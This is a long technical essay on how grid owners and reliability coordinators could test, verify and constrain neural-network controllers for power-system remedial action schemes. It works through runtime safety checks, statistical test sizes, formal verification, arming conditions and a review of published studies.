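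A one-second delay is acceptable here because an overheating line usually allows more time than that. It would be far too long at Jim Bridger, but the scheme there recalculates its response to every listed event every 200 milliseconds, so it only has to look up the response when a line fails. A learned controller could also plan its actions in advance, and a separate device could test each one before any event occurs.

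A carefully trained network and an untrained one would get the same result on this test, so an owner might object that it is unfair. For the same reason, passing would show only that the grid can survive the network's mistakes. The owner would still need other evidence that the network is better than the scheme it replaces.

### What a runtime check can do

A runtime check tests each proposed action before the controller carries it out, so unlike a fallback it can stop a harmful trip or switching action. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a check, which he calls a safety shield, on simulated grids. The policy could do nothing or disconnect one line. For each proposal, the check simulated the grid one step ahead. If it predicted that any line would exceed 98% of its limit, it blocked the action and the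 controller did nothing instead. (The paper also describes a search for the nearest safe action, but its appendix specifies doing nothing.)

Malik compared a single policy that chose actions directly with a two-level design, in which a policy chose a target grid layout and a lower layer implemented it. He trained the policies on a small grid with 14 substations. In the hardest test, he forced a line out of service and averaged the results over 20 episodes of up to 200 steps.

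| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single policy with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The simple check roughly tripled how long the single policy survived, but it did not keep the lines within their limits. With the check running, the average peak was still 14% above the limit, although Malik describes safety as a hard constraint that holds however good the policy is.

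The two-level controller did much better, but its check blocked only one action in every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. The outage results do not include the two-level policy without the check, so they cannot show how much the check contributed.

Malik also ran the controllers, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. The two-level policy's peak loading there was 98% without a check and 87% with one, which blocked 12.4 actions per episode. But every version survived all 200 steps, including the single policy with no check, which peaked at 88%. Malik reports no forced outages in that test, so it is weak evidence either way on whether large grids need the check.

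### When blocking an action makes things worse

The 114% peak is less surprising because the check replaced blocked actions with doing nothing, which cannot relieve an overload that an outage has already caused. A fixed threshold can even block an action that would reduce an overload. If a line is at 120% of its limit and the policy's switching action would bring it down to 105%, the check blocks the action because 105% is above the 98% threshold, and the line stays at 120%.

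The same thing could happen at the eight-unit plant. Suppose line A fails while the plant is producing 750 MW, and the network proposes to trip two full units, which would leave 550 MW on line B. A check that enforces a 500 MW limit would block this action and leave all 750 MW on the line. The check would improve security but reduce dependability. It should replace a blocked action with the conventional scheme's, which here would trip three units and leave 450 MW.

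Falling back to the conventional scheme also makes a mistaken block much less harmful. If the check wrongly blocks the network's ideal action at 640 MW, the conventional scheme trips only 60 MW more than necessary. If the check substituted doing nothing, line B would be 140 MW over its rating. An owner should still count the blocks, because if the check replaces most of the controller's actions, the owner is mostly running the old scheme at greater expense.

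### What the check's model can miss

In Malik's experiments, the check made its predictions with the same simulator that represented the real grid. A check on a real grid would have to rely on an approximate model, and Malik acknowledges that this model would need to be fast. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the check works when its model is wrong.

Some of these errors would be ordinary. If hot weather has reduced line B's safe capacity to 450 MW but the model still uses 500 MW, the check will approve an action that leaves 490 MW on the line. If a faulty contact shows line A as closed when it is open, the network may fail to trip anything and the check may miss the mistake, because both use the same false input. Giving the check its own sensors would help, but experience at Jim Bridger suggests the two sets of readings will sometimes disagree near a threshold.

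The model may also leave out the most relevant danger. A check that calculates only line loadings would be of little use at Jim Bridger, where the main concern is whether the generators stay in step. The western grid's criteria limit the voltage drop there to 30% in the first swing after a fault, and a steady-flow calculation does not include that swing. Such a check would also have approved the earlier switching action that moved 100 MW from the north line to the south line, because every line stayed within its rating, even though another company's scheme disarmed.

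Looking only one step ahead misses slower problems, such as an action that is harmless now but causes an overload as demand rises over the next hour. Malik suggests simulating several steps, which would catch more of them but take longer and depend more on forecasts.

The check and the fallback are components too, so they also need to pass Parts 4.1.4 and 4.1.5. If the check's processor fails, control should go to the conventional scheme, not the unchecked network. Duplicate processors and voting are worthwhile here because they protect against broken hardware, and engineers can review the check's rule directly. The simulation behind that rule needs its own validation, preferably against recorded grid events.

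## What can replace a complete check of the logic?

Under PRC-012-2, the reliability coordinator confirms before a scheme enters service that its logic links the right actions to the right events and conditions. Under Requirement R8, the owner must then run a functional test at least every six or twelve years, depending on the scheme's tier. The plant's sixteen-row table makes both checks easy. With the network instead of the table, the owner can still do most of the functional test, but not the part that shows whether the actions are right.

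### What the functional test covers

R8 concerns the scheme's overall performance and the parts that no other standard covers, mainly the controllers that process the logic. Relays and batteries have their own maintenance standard, PRC-005. The test should find latent failures, faults that nobody notices until the scheme has to act. As NERC describes it, technicians run the scheme "with known System states and expected results", using the in-service settings and logic. The scheme has to detect each state and take the correct action within the expected time.

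Testing from the sensors all the way to the breakers is not feasible for many schemes, so the owner may test in segments. In one of NERC's examples, a relay sends a measurement to an industrial controller. The technician checks that the measurement arrives, that the controller processes it and produces the right output, and that the control signal gets back to the relay. The six- or twelve-year test interval applies to each segment separately. The owner may count a correct operation in a real event as a test of the segments that took part.

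A technician can test the eight-unit plant's whole table in an afternoon. The program compares the flow with three thresholds: 500, 600 and 700 MW. Testing just below and just above each one, in all four combinations of line positions, takes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 tests and covers every row. If the scheme is right at 501 and 599 MW, it is also right at 560 MW, because the program treats all three flows alike.

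This shortcut does not work for the network. Its 200 measurements have far too many combinations to test. Its 512 internal nodes are probably the common type, whose output stays at zero up to some level and then rises in a straight line. Each node can be on or off, so the network follows a different formula in each of a vast number of regions, and no document shows where the boundaries between them are. Correct actions at 501 and 599 MW therefore do not guarantee a correct action at 560 MW, or at 501 MW with a different voltage elsewhere.

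The technician can still check that measurements arrive, that trip signals reach the breakers and that everything happens in time. They can also replay a few hundred stored cases and compare the outputs with those of the copy that the coordinator approved. A difference would reveal a corrupted file, a wrong version or a faulty processor. But the expected results come from the approved network itself, so a pass shows only that the owner installed it correctly, not that it makes good decisions.

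The credit for real operations should be narrower for the same reason. If the learned controller responds well to a line failure at 640 MW, its inputs, wiring and breakers evidently work, and the owner can restart the test interval for those segments. But that one good decision is very little evidence about what the controller would decide at 750 MW.

### Tests without a right answer

Without a table, the technician also has no agreed action to compare with the network's output. In the earlier example, line A fails while six units run at 100 MW and one at 40 MW, and the action in the table is to trip two full units. However, tripping any one of 56 sets of up to three running units would bring line B within its rating. These sets remove between 140 and 300 MW, so some waste a lot of generation.

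The coordinator can specify an acceptable outcome instead of an expected action. For example, line B must end at or below 500 MW, and the network may trip at most 100 MW more than the minimum. Of the 56 sets, 36 would pass. Somebody has to choose the 100 MW limit, and should do so before the tests, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a limit that the network has already met.

Tests of security keep an exact answer. When both lines are healthy, the network should trip nothing, whatever its other measurements show.

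Topology controllers are harder to judge because a switching action that looks good now may cause trouble hours later. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) compared their learned controller with a reference program that simulates the candidate actions one step ahead and picks the best. On a simulated 14-substation grid, the learned controller kept the grid running as long as the reference did, 2,017 steps on average. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions, it achieved 94.6% of the reference's reward and took about 1 millisecond per decision, compared with 184 for the reference.

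A reference like this is a sensible benchmark, but it can also be wrong because it looks only one step ahead. It also takes more computation as the grid grows. For their largest grid, Dogoulis and Cordy replaced it with a specialised controller adapted from a competition winner, which is good to compare against but can't be relied on to give the right answers.

### How many clean tests are enough?

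Once the coordinator has set a pass mark, the owner can run the network on many random cases and count the failures. Suppose the network fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the owner needs enough cases that a network with rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

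The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one case fails, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000, and if two fail, it rises to about 63,000.

Hoeffding's inequality required nearly as many cases (26,500) to estimate the error rate to within only one percentage point. The new bound is about a hundred times tighter because it uses the fact that nothing failed.

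A computer running 1,000 queries a second can collect the network's outputs for 30,000 cases in half a minute, although simulating each action's effect on the grid takes longer. Running the same cases through the installed equipment at one a minute would take 500 hours. The large test should therefore use a copy of the network, and the few hundred replayed cases should be run on the installed equipment.

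The owner also has to say what one in 10,000 refers to. If a line fails about once a year, a network that misses one line failure in 10,000 is very dependable. But a network that decides once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, so wrongly tripping units in one decision out of 10,000 would mean over 3,000 false trips a year. Keeping false trips to one in ten years requires an error rate of about one in 315 million, for which the rule requires roughly 950 million clean cases. Running them would take eleven days at 1,000 queries a second, which is feasible if the owner can find that many cases that really differ from one another.

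### When a clean result misleads

The formula assumes independent cases, but each moment on a grid depends heavily on the one before. Zetto and colleagues held out about 100 simulated four-week scenarios for testing, each with 8,064 five-minute steps. If a controller got through all 100 without a blackout, the owner could claim a failure rate below about 3% per scenario. The owner could not get a much lower rate by dividing 3 by the total of over 800,000 steps, because the steps are not independent cases.

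The cases must also resemble what the controller will meet in service. Suppose the plant's network fails in one of every ten line failures when the plant produces more than 750 MW, and never otherwise. The owner draws test cases from last year's records, when output exceeded 750 MW only 0.02% of the time. The failure rate on such cases is 2 in 100,000, so a test of 30,000 cases has a 55% chance of finding no failures. The next summer is hot, and the plant runs above 750 MW for a tenth of the time. The failure rate rises to 1 in 100, a hundred times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

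The coordinator could prevent this by requiring 30,000 clean cases in each of the table's three bands above 500 MW, or 90,000 in all. The flaw above 750 MW would then show up almost immediately. This works for quantities that someone thought to divide into bands, but it helps less with the other measurements, because there are too many to divide them all.

Finally, the simulator has to be right about the outcomes. Let e be the chance that a case looks safe in the simulator but would fail on the real grid. The real failure rate is then at most

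p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + e,

and more simulated cases reduce only the first term. To estimate e, the owner has to compare the simulator with real events. If it correctly reproduces all of 60 recorded line failures, the same rule gives 3/60, so e could still be as high as 5%. Next to that, the difference between one failure in 10,000 and one in a million simulated cases hardly matters.

This is somewhat too pessimistic. The equations for power flow are well established, so engineers have reasons besides the 60 recorded events to trust a simulator, and the studies behind conventional schemes also depend on simulators. But a learned controller is more exposed to simulator errors. Training favours actions that score well in the simulator, including those that do so only because of a mistake in it. An engineer designing a scheme might notice that such an action makes no physical sense.

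*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with grid operators, lists several known gaps in the simulator behind most topology research. The data are realistic but synthetic, and the benchmark's grids have at most 118 substations, while real transmission grids can have thousands of buses (connection points). Simulated outages occur at random, whereas operators must be ready for the loss of any single element. The simulator disconnects a line if an overload lasts too long, while real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. Its five-minute time steps are also much too long to show generators losing synchronism.

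### What current benchmarks show

Marchesini and colleagues tested three standard learning methods on switching tasks in these simulated grids. They also tested adding a hand-written rule that does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity, and another that also restores the original layout when the danger has passed. The table gives the best score from any method, with the controller limited to 50 possible actions. The score is the average share of a month that the grid stays in operation.

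| Simulated grid | Learned policy alone | With a hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 7% | 28% |

The rules made a very large difference. Adding the do-nothing rule alone raised one method from 7% to 86% on the smallest grid. On the larger grids, even the best combination lost the grid in the first third of the month on average, so a test that requires 30,000 clean cases isn't needed to show that these controllers aren't ready.

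The results probably understate what learned controllers can do, because Marchesini and colleagues used general-purpose methods and limited each run to 48 hours of computing. Dogoulis and Cordy used a more specialised design that first predicts how much each action would load the lines. On the hardest grid they tested, it kept the grid running for up to 284% more steps than one of those general-purpose methods.

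An owner can't cite a safety constraint in training as evidence that the finished controller respects it. When Marchesini and colleagues added explicit limits on overloads to the training objective, the resulting controllers for the smallest grid overloaded lines more severely than those trained without the limits. They suspect that the constrained problem was harder to learn.

On a 14-substation grid, the controller that Zetto and colleagues trained survived an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps (98.43%), with a standard deviation of 515 steps. This is close to the best score in the table, and they write that it effectively solves the benchmark. The percentage measures average survival time, not the share of scenarios the controller completed.

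These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how many scenarios ended early. If L is the number of steps lost in a scenario, the share of scenarios with any loss is at least

(mean of L)² / (mean of L²) = 127² / (127² + 515²) ≈ 5.7%.

So at least about six scenarios in 100 ended before the four weeks were over. (This figure is approximate because the published results average the best scores from four training runs.) At 5.7% per four weeks, a controller would lose its grid at least once in about half of all years. The test conditions are much harsher than a normal year, since a controller that does nothing survives only 10.5% of the steps. Even so, the failure rate is far above one in 10,000, and the test grid is far smaller than any real transmission system.

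### Proving a property for every input

Testing covers a sample of the network's inputs, while verification aims to prove something about all of them. The owner states a range for each input and a property that the output must have. The ranges together form a box, and a program calculates limits that the output cannot cross for any input in the box.

A tiny network shows how this works. Suppose line A is out, and a single input x measures the flow above 500 MW in hundreds of megawatts, so that x runs from 0 to 3. The network trips a unit whenever its output y is positive, where

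y = 0.6 − 0.5x + max(0, x − 1).

The owner wants to prove that it always trips a unit. Taken separately, the term −0.5x can be as low as −1.5 and the last term as low as 0, so y is at least 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the claim. It is too low because the two terms can't reach their minimums at the same flow. Splitting the range at x = 1 gives a tighter bound. Below 1, the last term is zero and y = 0.6 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.1. Above 1, y = 0.5x − 0.4, which is also at least 0.1. Together, the two cases prove that the output is positive for all of the infinitely many flows in the range.

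*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this for large networks. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it encloses each node's output between two straight lines and combines these into a limit for the whole network. If that limit is too loose, it splits the box of inputs in two and tries again, handling tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that time ran out, so the network could be safe or unsafe.

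The plant's owner could turn the sixteen-row table into a list of properties to prove. For the rows that call for tripping units, the owner would try to prove that the network always removes at least the flow minus 500 MW. For the rows that call for no tripping because both lines are in service, the owner would try to prove that the network never trips a unit. A reviewer can read such a list as easily as the table, and the network can still choose which units to trip.

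The number of inputs is a serious obstacle, since halving the range of each of 200 inputs would produce 2²⁰⁰ boxes. The verifier is designed to split only the inputs that matter most, but it may still run out of time. An owner can make the check easier by giving the network fewer inputs. This may do little harm to performance, because Zetto and colleagues found that a controller that received only line loadings survived 7,340 steps at its best, compared with 7,287 for one that received everything. The controller with fewer inputs also learned faster.

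A box also contains physically impossible combinations, such as line A being open and carrying 300 MW. The verifier may report a failure there that could never happen. Li and colleagues describe how to avoid this by proving that each input either lies outside the region of interest or has the property. Somebody then has to describe the physically possible region correctly, because the proof won't cover any real conditions they leave out.

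### The largest grids so far

The largest grid for which anyone appears to have verified a neural network has 793 buses. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) covers that grid and smaller ones, down to 57 buses. Its networks estimate the cheapest way to run the generators for a given demand without breaking the limits on voltages, lines and generators. The paper builds the verifier's worst-case bounds into training, which substantially reduces the worst violations, and then calculates a guaranteed worst case for every type of limit. That worst case may still break the limit, but the operator knows how large the violation could be.

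Their comparison of two designs is especially relevant to grid controllers. The first network chooses generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the resulting voltages and flows. The program works by repeated approximation, so the verifier cannot carry its bounds through the calculation. The second network predicts all the voltages itself, and simple formulas then give the flows. The verifier can handle those formulas, and it needs only the voltages at a line's two ends to check that line.

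The second design's drawback is that the predicted voltages may not exactly match the demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the whole system. The proof therefore covers the predicted voltages, and the real ones may differ slightly.

A learned topology controller has the same difficulty as the first design. It chooses a switching action, and a program normally computes the resulting flows by repeated approximation. An owner could substitute a simplified linear calculation that the verifier can handle, but would have to show separately that it is accurate enough. The eight-unit plant avoids this problem because the load on line B is the flow minus the tripped output.

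The 793-bus result also concerns single decisions. It shows that one set of generator settings is acceptable for one level of demand, but doesn't cover what happens when a controller acts, the grid responds and the controller acts again.

### Proofs about behaviour over time

To prove that a controlled grid settles down after a disturbance, engineers use a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity V that behaves like the energy of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the desired operating point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

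V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state), with κ between 0 and 1.

If κ is 0.1, V shrinks by at least a tenth per step and falls below a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps. If the condition holds throughout the region where V is below some level, the effects of any disturbance that leaves the grid in that region die away.

A grid can settle down eventually and still do damage on the way. A barrier certificate deals with this. It uses a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, and requires that

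dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some positive α.

If h is the frequency minus 59.5 Hz and α is 0.5 per second, then at 59.9 Hz the frequency may fall by at most 0.2 Hz per second. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the frequency approaches 59.5 Hz, so the frequency never drops below that limit.

In both cases, Li and colleagues combine the controller, the grid equations and the certificate into one large function, and the verifier then tries to prove the inequality over a whole region. The result is a real proof, but only about those equations. If they leave out a delay or a neighbouring controller, the proof does not cover the actual grid.

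The methods suit controllers that make continuous adjustments better than those that trip or switch. When the plant loses three units, the grid's equations and operating point change, so the owner would need to show that the new grid is stable and that the old one is in a safe state when the change happens.

### A stable controller that still missed its limit

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, built such a proof into training. A microgrid is a small local grid, and theirs runs on diesel generators and wind turbines. Their neural network briefly draws extra power from the turbines when the frequency drops. It learned by copying solutions that an optimisation program computed in advance, and the training procedure allowed only networks for which a Lyapunov function exists.

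An experiment with a simpler linear controller shows why this helps. Without a stability condition, the controller kept the frequency above the limit during the first dip, but then the oscillations grew. The controller would have passed a test that ended after the first dip. With the condition, the frequency recovered and stayed stable.

The Lyapunov proof for the neural network uses a linear model with only four quantities: the generator's speed, its mechanical power, the position of its fuel valve and the speed of the turbine. Kamal and colleagues then simulated a detailed nonlinear microgrid with 33 nodes, two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW turbines. After a sudden 0.75 MW imbalance, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the network, but with the network it fell only to about 59.5 Hz, the safety limit. This result is encouraging, but they tested only a few disturbances on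 the detailed model, and the proof does not cover that model.

Stability also doesn't guarantee that the frequency stays within its limit. Even on the four-quantity model, some trajectories dipped slightly below the limit because the network had copied the optimisation imperfectly. Kamal and colleagues point out that such short dips would not usually trigger load shedding, and that an owner could set a stricter limit to allow for them. That is reasonable, but the owner would have to choose the extra margin from simulations, because the proof doesn't provide one.

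They also changed the controller after the proof. In the detailed simulation, they set small outputs to zero so that the turbines would not react to the network's minor errors. The stability condition they derived doesn't include this step. The change may well be harmless, but an owner who asked a coordinator to rely on the proof would have to redo it for the controller as installed.

### How much better could any controller do?

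A different kind of certificate helps where nobody knows the right action. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (Chertkov, 2026) compares a controller with the best possible one. Simulation gives the controller's cost, which covers both the disturbance and the control effort. Chertkov then solves an easier problem, in which imaginary controls act wherever the grid has random disturbances, to find a cost that no real controller can beat. Replacing the present controller can therefore lower the cost by at most the difference between the two.

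For a 118-bus test grid after a severe loss of load, a simple generator controller came within 2.8% of the best possible cost when random disturbances were equally strong everywhere. When their strength varied from place to place, the method could guarantee only that the controller was within 39% of the best, though the actual gap may have been smaller. That limit fell to 1.2% after Chertkov changed how the cost function penalizes control at each generator, with the same total control available.

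Chertkov also applied the method to a 39-bus grid. In both cases the model has lossless lines and random disturbances that do not depend on the state of the grid, and the controllers were not learned. The method should in principle also work for a learned policy, since it only requires simulating the policy. But the lower limit comes from random sampling, which tends to overestimate it and so makes the gap look too small. Chertkov derives a correction with guaranteed confidence, but finds it too weak to be informative at practical settings. The percentages are therefore good estimates but not strict proof.

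A controller can also be close to the best possible cost and still be unsafe. If no controller could prevent an overload after a particular event, one within 2.8% of the best would not prevent it either. A coordinator could use the result to decide whether an owner should keep improving the controller, but not whether to connect it.

### Dividing the work between proof and testing

For the eight-unit plant, the coordinator could ask for proof where the right answer is exact. When both lines are in service, the network should never trip a unit. Random testing handles false trips worst because the network makes so many decisions. A proof covering every case with both lines in service would replace hundreds of millions of test cases, provided that the measurements reaching the network are correct.

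Testing can cover more of the validation when the network is responding to a line failure. The owner can prove that the network always trips enough, and use the 90,000 cases to measure how much it trips unnecessarily and to check in a detailed simulation whether voltages and frequency stay within their limits. The owner should put more effort into comparing that simulation with recorded events than into adding cases.

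The owner can concentrate tests on the boxes that the verifier leaves unknown when time runs out. If the owner can neither prove the property in some region nor find enough realistic cases to test it, the coordinator can bar the network from acting there and leave that region to the conventional scheme.

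## What could do the work of arming conditions?

The eight-unit plant's conventional scheme arms only when the flow exceeds 500 MW. Suppose that happens for a tenth of the year. During the other 7,884 hours the scheme cannot trip anything, so operators can leave it out of their plans and engineers don't need to simulate contingencies for it. The plant's neural network, by contrast, reads its 200 measurements every second of the year, and any of those readings could lead it to trip a unit.

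An arming device outside the network can greatly reduce the testing required. For a controller that decides once a second, showing that false trips happen no more than once in ten years takes roughly 950 million clean test cases. If the device blocks the network's trip commands below 500 MW, the network has a tenth as many chances to go wrong, and 95 million cases are enough. If the device also waits for a line to open, the network cannot trip a unit while both lines are healthy, whatever its weights are, unless the device receives a false signal that a line has opened. Engineers already know how to guard against such signals.

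### Arming by hand and by machine

When a dispatcher arms a scheme by hand, arming it and putting it in service may be the same step. An automatically armed scheme can be in service but unarmed, so NERC treats "in service" and "armed" as separate states for operators' displays. For a learned controller without arming conditions, the display would show only that it is in service, and an operator could not tell from that whether it might act in the next minute.

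The component-failure test also covers automatic arming. If the device that compares the flow with 500 MW breaks while the plant is sending out 750 MW, the scheme will do nothing when line A fails, just as if a trip relay had broken. With manual arming, the equivalent failure is the dispatcher overlooking the instruction.

Two of the twelve items on the coordinator's checklist concern arming. The coordinator must confirm that any arming conditions suit the scheme's objectives, and that the owner has clearly described a reliable way to arm the scheme. However, NERC lets an owner state that a scheme needs no arming conditions. The owner of a learned controller, which needs these two checks most, could write "none" and comply fully, and the coordinator would lose both.

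There are at least three ways to combine learning with arming. The table applies them to the plant.

| What is learned | Arming | Trigger | Units to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Flow above 500 MW | Line A or B opens | Neural network |
| The arming level | Formula fitted to simulations | Line A or B opens | Sixteen-row table |
| The decision to act | Classifier | Classifier | Fixed list of responses |

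### A learned action behind a written trigger

In *Deep Learning-Based Adaptive Remedial Action Scheme with Security Margin*, Zhao, You and colleagues (2021) left the trigger unchanged and trained a network to choose the size of the response. They studied WECC-1, a real scheme. In their version, the scheme splits the western grid into a northern and a southern island when two lines between California and Oregon trip. One island then has too much generation and the other too little. The scheme has to correct both quickly enough to keep their frequencies between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz.

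The simplest correction is to replace the whole flow that the split interrupted, but this is usually more than the grid needs. In one simulated hour on 1 January, it meant cutting 6,073 MW of load when 4,929 MW was enough. The network had to predict the smallest sufficient correction from conditions before the split, including each generator's output, each load's size and the grid's inertia (the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency).

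Zhao and colleagues used a simplified 240-bus model of the western grid and 8,786 hourly operating conditions covering one year. Wind and solar supplied between 0.2% and 49.2% of generation across these conditions. For each hour, they ran repeated simulations to find the right answer. They used 80% of the cases for training and validation and kept 20% for testing.

An ordinary training objective treats errors in both directions alike, but here they have different consequences. Correcting too much wastes some load or generation, while correcting too little lets the frequency leave its band. If Z is the right correction and Ẑ the network's prediction, the loss that training minimised was

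E = (Ẑ − Z)² if |Ẑ| > |Z|, and E = [N(Ẑ − Z)]² if |Ẑ| < |Z|.

When N is 20, a 100 MW shortfall counts as much as a 2,000 MW overshoot. The table gives the results on the test cases.

| Method | Average error in the two islands | Cases with both frequencies in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Network, N = 1 | 3.5% and 3.0% | 58.09% |
| Network, N = 3 | 3.8% and 3.1% | 73.14% |
| Network, N = 10 | 8.9% and 5.9% | 91.78% |
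| Network, N = 20 | 18.4% and 11.4% | 97.77% |
| Conventional rule | 5.7% and 14.1% | 33.78% |

The least accurate network was the safest, so a reviewer who compared average errors would have approved a less safe one. The drawback is the large margin, since an excess of 11.4% on a correction of 4,929 MW is about 560 MW.

The comparison with the conventional rule is somewhat unfair. Zhao and colleagues built the rule from four typical operating conditions and aimed it at exactly 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, so a small error in the wrong direction could put a case outside the band. An engineer would normally add a margin. The network with N at 1 also had no deliberate margin, so its 58.09% is the fairer figure to compare with the rule's 33.78%, and it is still a clear improvement.

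Even the best network failed in 2.23% of cases, or about 39 of some 1,757, which is far more than one in 10,000. These failures are less serious than they sound, because ordinary frequency relays would then disconnect more load or generation. But the simulations scaled all the load in each island by the same proportion instead of tripping particular customers and generators, and they represented generator trips as increases in load. A real generator trip removes inertia as well as power, so the frequency would behave differently.

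For a coordinator, the main advantage is that the network cannot split the western grid by mistake, because it has no part in the decision to split. Both checklist items on arming can stay as they are, and an authority limit can bound the correction. The remaining tests check whether the network picks the right amount after one known event.

No later study appears to have taken this scheme closer to service. Three of its authors contributed to *ML-Based Power System Stability Assessment Considering Network Topology Changes*, by Jia, Dong and colleagues, which uses a model of the western grid with more than 20,000 buses. The study's method predicts how close the grid is to instability but does not choose an action. The idea of learning only the response is common, however. Zhou and Zhu tested their load-shedding networks on a 118-bus grid and a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas. The review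 *Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems* (2023) describes another load-shedding network with a risk-averse loss function.

### A learned arming level inside written logic

The second design leaves the actions in a table and learns when to arm. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried this for the Jim Bridger scheme with its owner, PacifiCorp, and a neighbouring utility, Idaho Power. *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization* (Fan, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) describes how the scheme identifies which of more than 600 grid states applies, looks up the coefficients for that state and uses them to calculate its arming levels. With 38 contingencies, there are over 22,800 combinations of state and contingency.

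Engineers had set the coefficients from experience and by manual tuning, deliberately erring on the side of caution. Cautious settings cost money when they make the scheme trip a generator unnecessarily. Fan and colleagues estimated that better settings would be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Their method works backwards from the point at which the grid becomes unsafe:

1. They took a year of readings, 17,520 in all, and chose 365 points that preserved the relationships between the main flows.
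2. A program generated 11,670 grid conditions from a single planning case for summer 2017. Of the 365 points, 295 had a match within 20 MW.
3. Starting from each match, the program raised the flow on the main path out of the plant in steps of 20 MW until it could find no workable condition.
4. Simulated faults then showed the highest flow at which voltages still recovered properly. For example, voltage at a bus serving customers must not stay below 80% of its earlier level for more than two seconds.
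5. Machine learning fitted a formula that predicts this limit from the state of the grid.

Only 116 of the 295 series could start a dynamic simulation. Fan and colleagues blame some of the failures on inaccurate or outdated equipment models in the planning cases. The failures reduced the sample size, and if the 179 missing series had something in common, such as a particular generator with a faulty model, there is also no evidence for the formula under those conditions.

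The simulations supplied 100 candidate inputs, including 74 bus voltages and angles. A linear formula with 100 coefficients can fit 116 cases closely even if most of the inputs are irrelevant. Fan and colleagues ranked the inputs to drop the weaker ones, but found that the selected inputs still overlapped strongly. They compared the formula's predictions with simulation for 12 randomly chosen cases. Even if a coordinator had set a tolerance and all 12 cases had met it, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

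With so few cases, linear regression did better than a neural network. That helps a reviewer, who can read a linear formula and calculate the highest and lowest arming levels it can produce. An owner who can get most of the benefit from such a formula has little reason to ask a coordinator to approve anything more complicated.

A learned arming level that is too low arms the scheme unnecessarily, which does no harm until a line opens. But a level that is too high leaves the scheme unarmed when it is needed, so the owner should set a fixed ceiling. Suppose line B at the eight-unit plant can carry 550 MW for half an hour, long enough for operators to reduce output. A formula could then move the arming level anywhere up to 550 MW, and the worst result would be an overload that operators have time to fix. If the formula loses one of its inputs, the level should return to 500 MW.

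Under the present rules, a learned arming level could go unreviewed. In an example from NERC, an owner lowers an arming level from 500 to 450 MW and changes nothing else. This is not a functional modification, so it needs no new approval. The exemption is sensible when an engineer adjusts a setting after a study, but it would also cover a program that recalculates the level every few minutes. The coordinator should approve the formula and its permitted range before the program starts, and need not approve each change after that.

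Fan and colleagues could validate their coefficients only by simulation, because PacifiCorp had no spare copy of the scheme to test on. They also noted that no standard or regulation covered such validation. PNNL lists a 2021 patent for the software and offers it to utilities in *TRAST, Preventative Measures for Real-World Reliability*. Nothing published appears to show that PacifiCorp put the learned coefficients into service.

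### A classifier that decides whether to act

The third design does not use written conditions. Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)*, describe a scheme from Texas A&M University and Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory. Its classifier uses electrical measurements and traffic on the control network to label the situation as normal, a cyber disturbance, a physical disturbance or both. This label guides the response. The motive is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a cyberattack or an extreme storm will unfold.

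Most of the tests used a very small grid with nine buses. In one set, the team simulated 50 scenarios of about two minutes each, including short circuits and attacks that sent false trip commands. They scored the classifier by how often it rated a disturbed sample as more suspicious than an undisturbed one. One version scored 0.98 for cyber disturbances. For physical disturbances, the kind a conventional scheme handles, the better of two versions scored 0.87, which means it ranked 13% of the pairs wrongly.

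A later version of the classifier made no errors on its validation data. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because they had only 600 samples, ran each simulation once and had no independent test set. Only about 89 of the validation samples were normal, so the false alarm rate could still be 3.3%. Each sample covers 32 seconds, and a year contains about 986,000 such periods, so at that rate the classifier could raise about 33,000 false alarms a year. It could also miss 9% of disturbances, since only about 31 of the validation samples contained one.

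The team also tried a larger grid with 39 buses, where an attacker falsified measurements from one substation. The response worked, and the control network rerouted its traffic around that substation. But the team had to assume that something had detected the attack, because the intended detector did not work properly with the simulator. They also did not test the classifier on this case.

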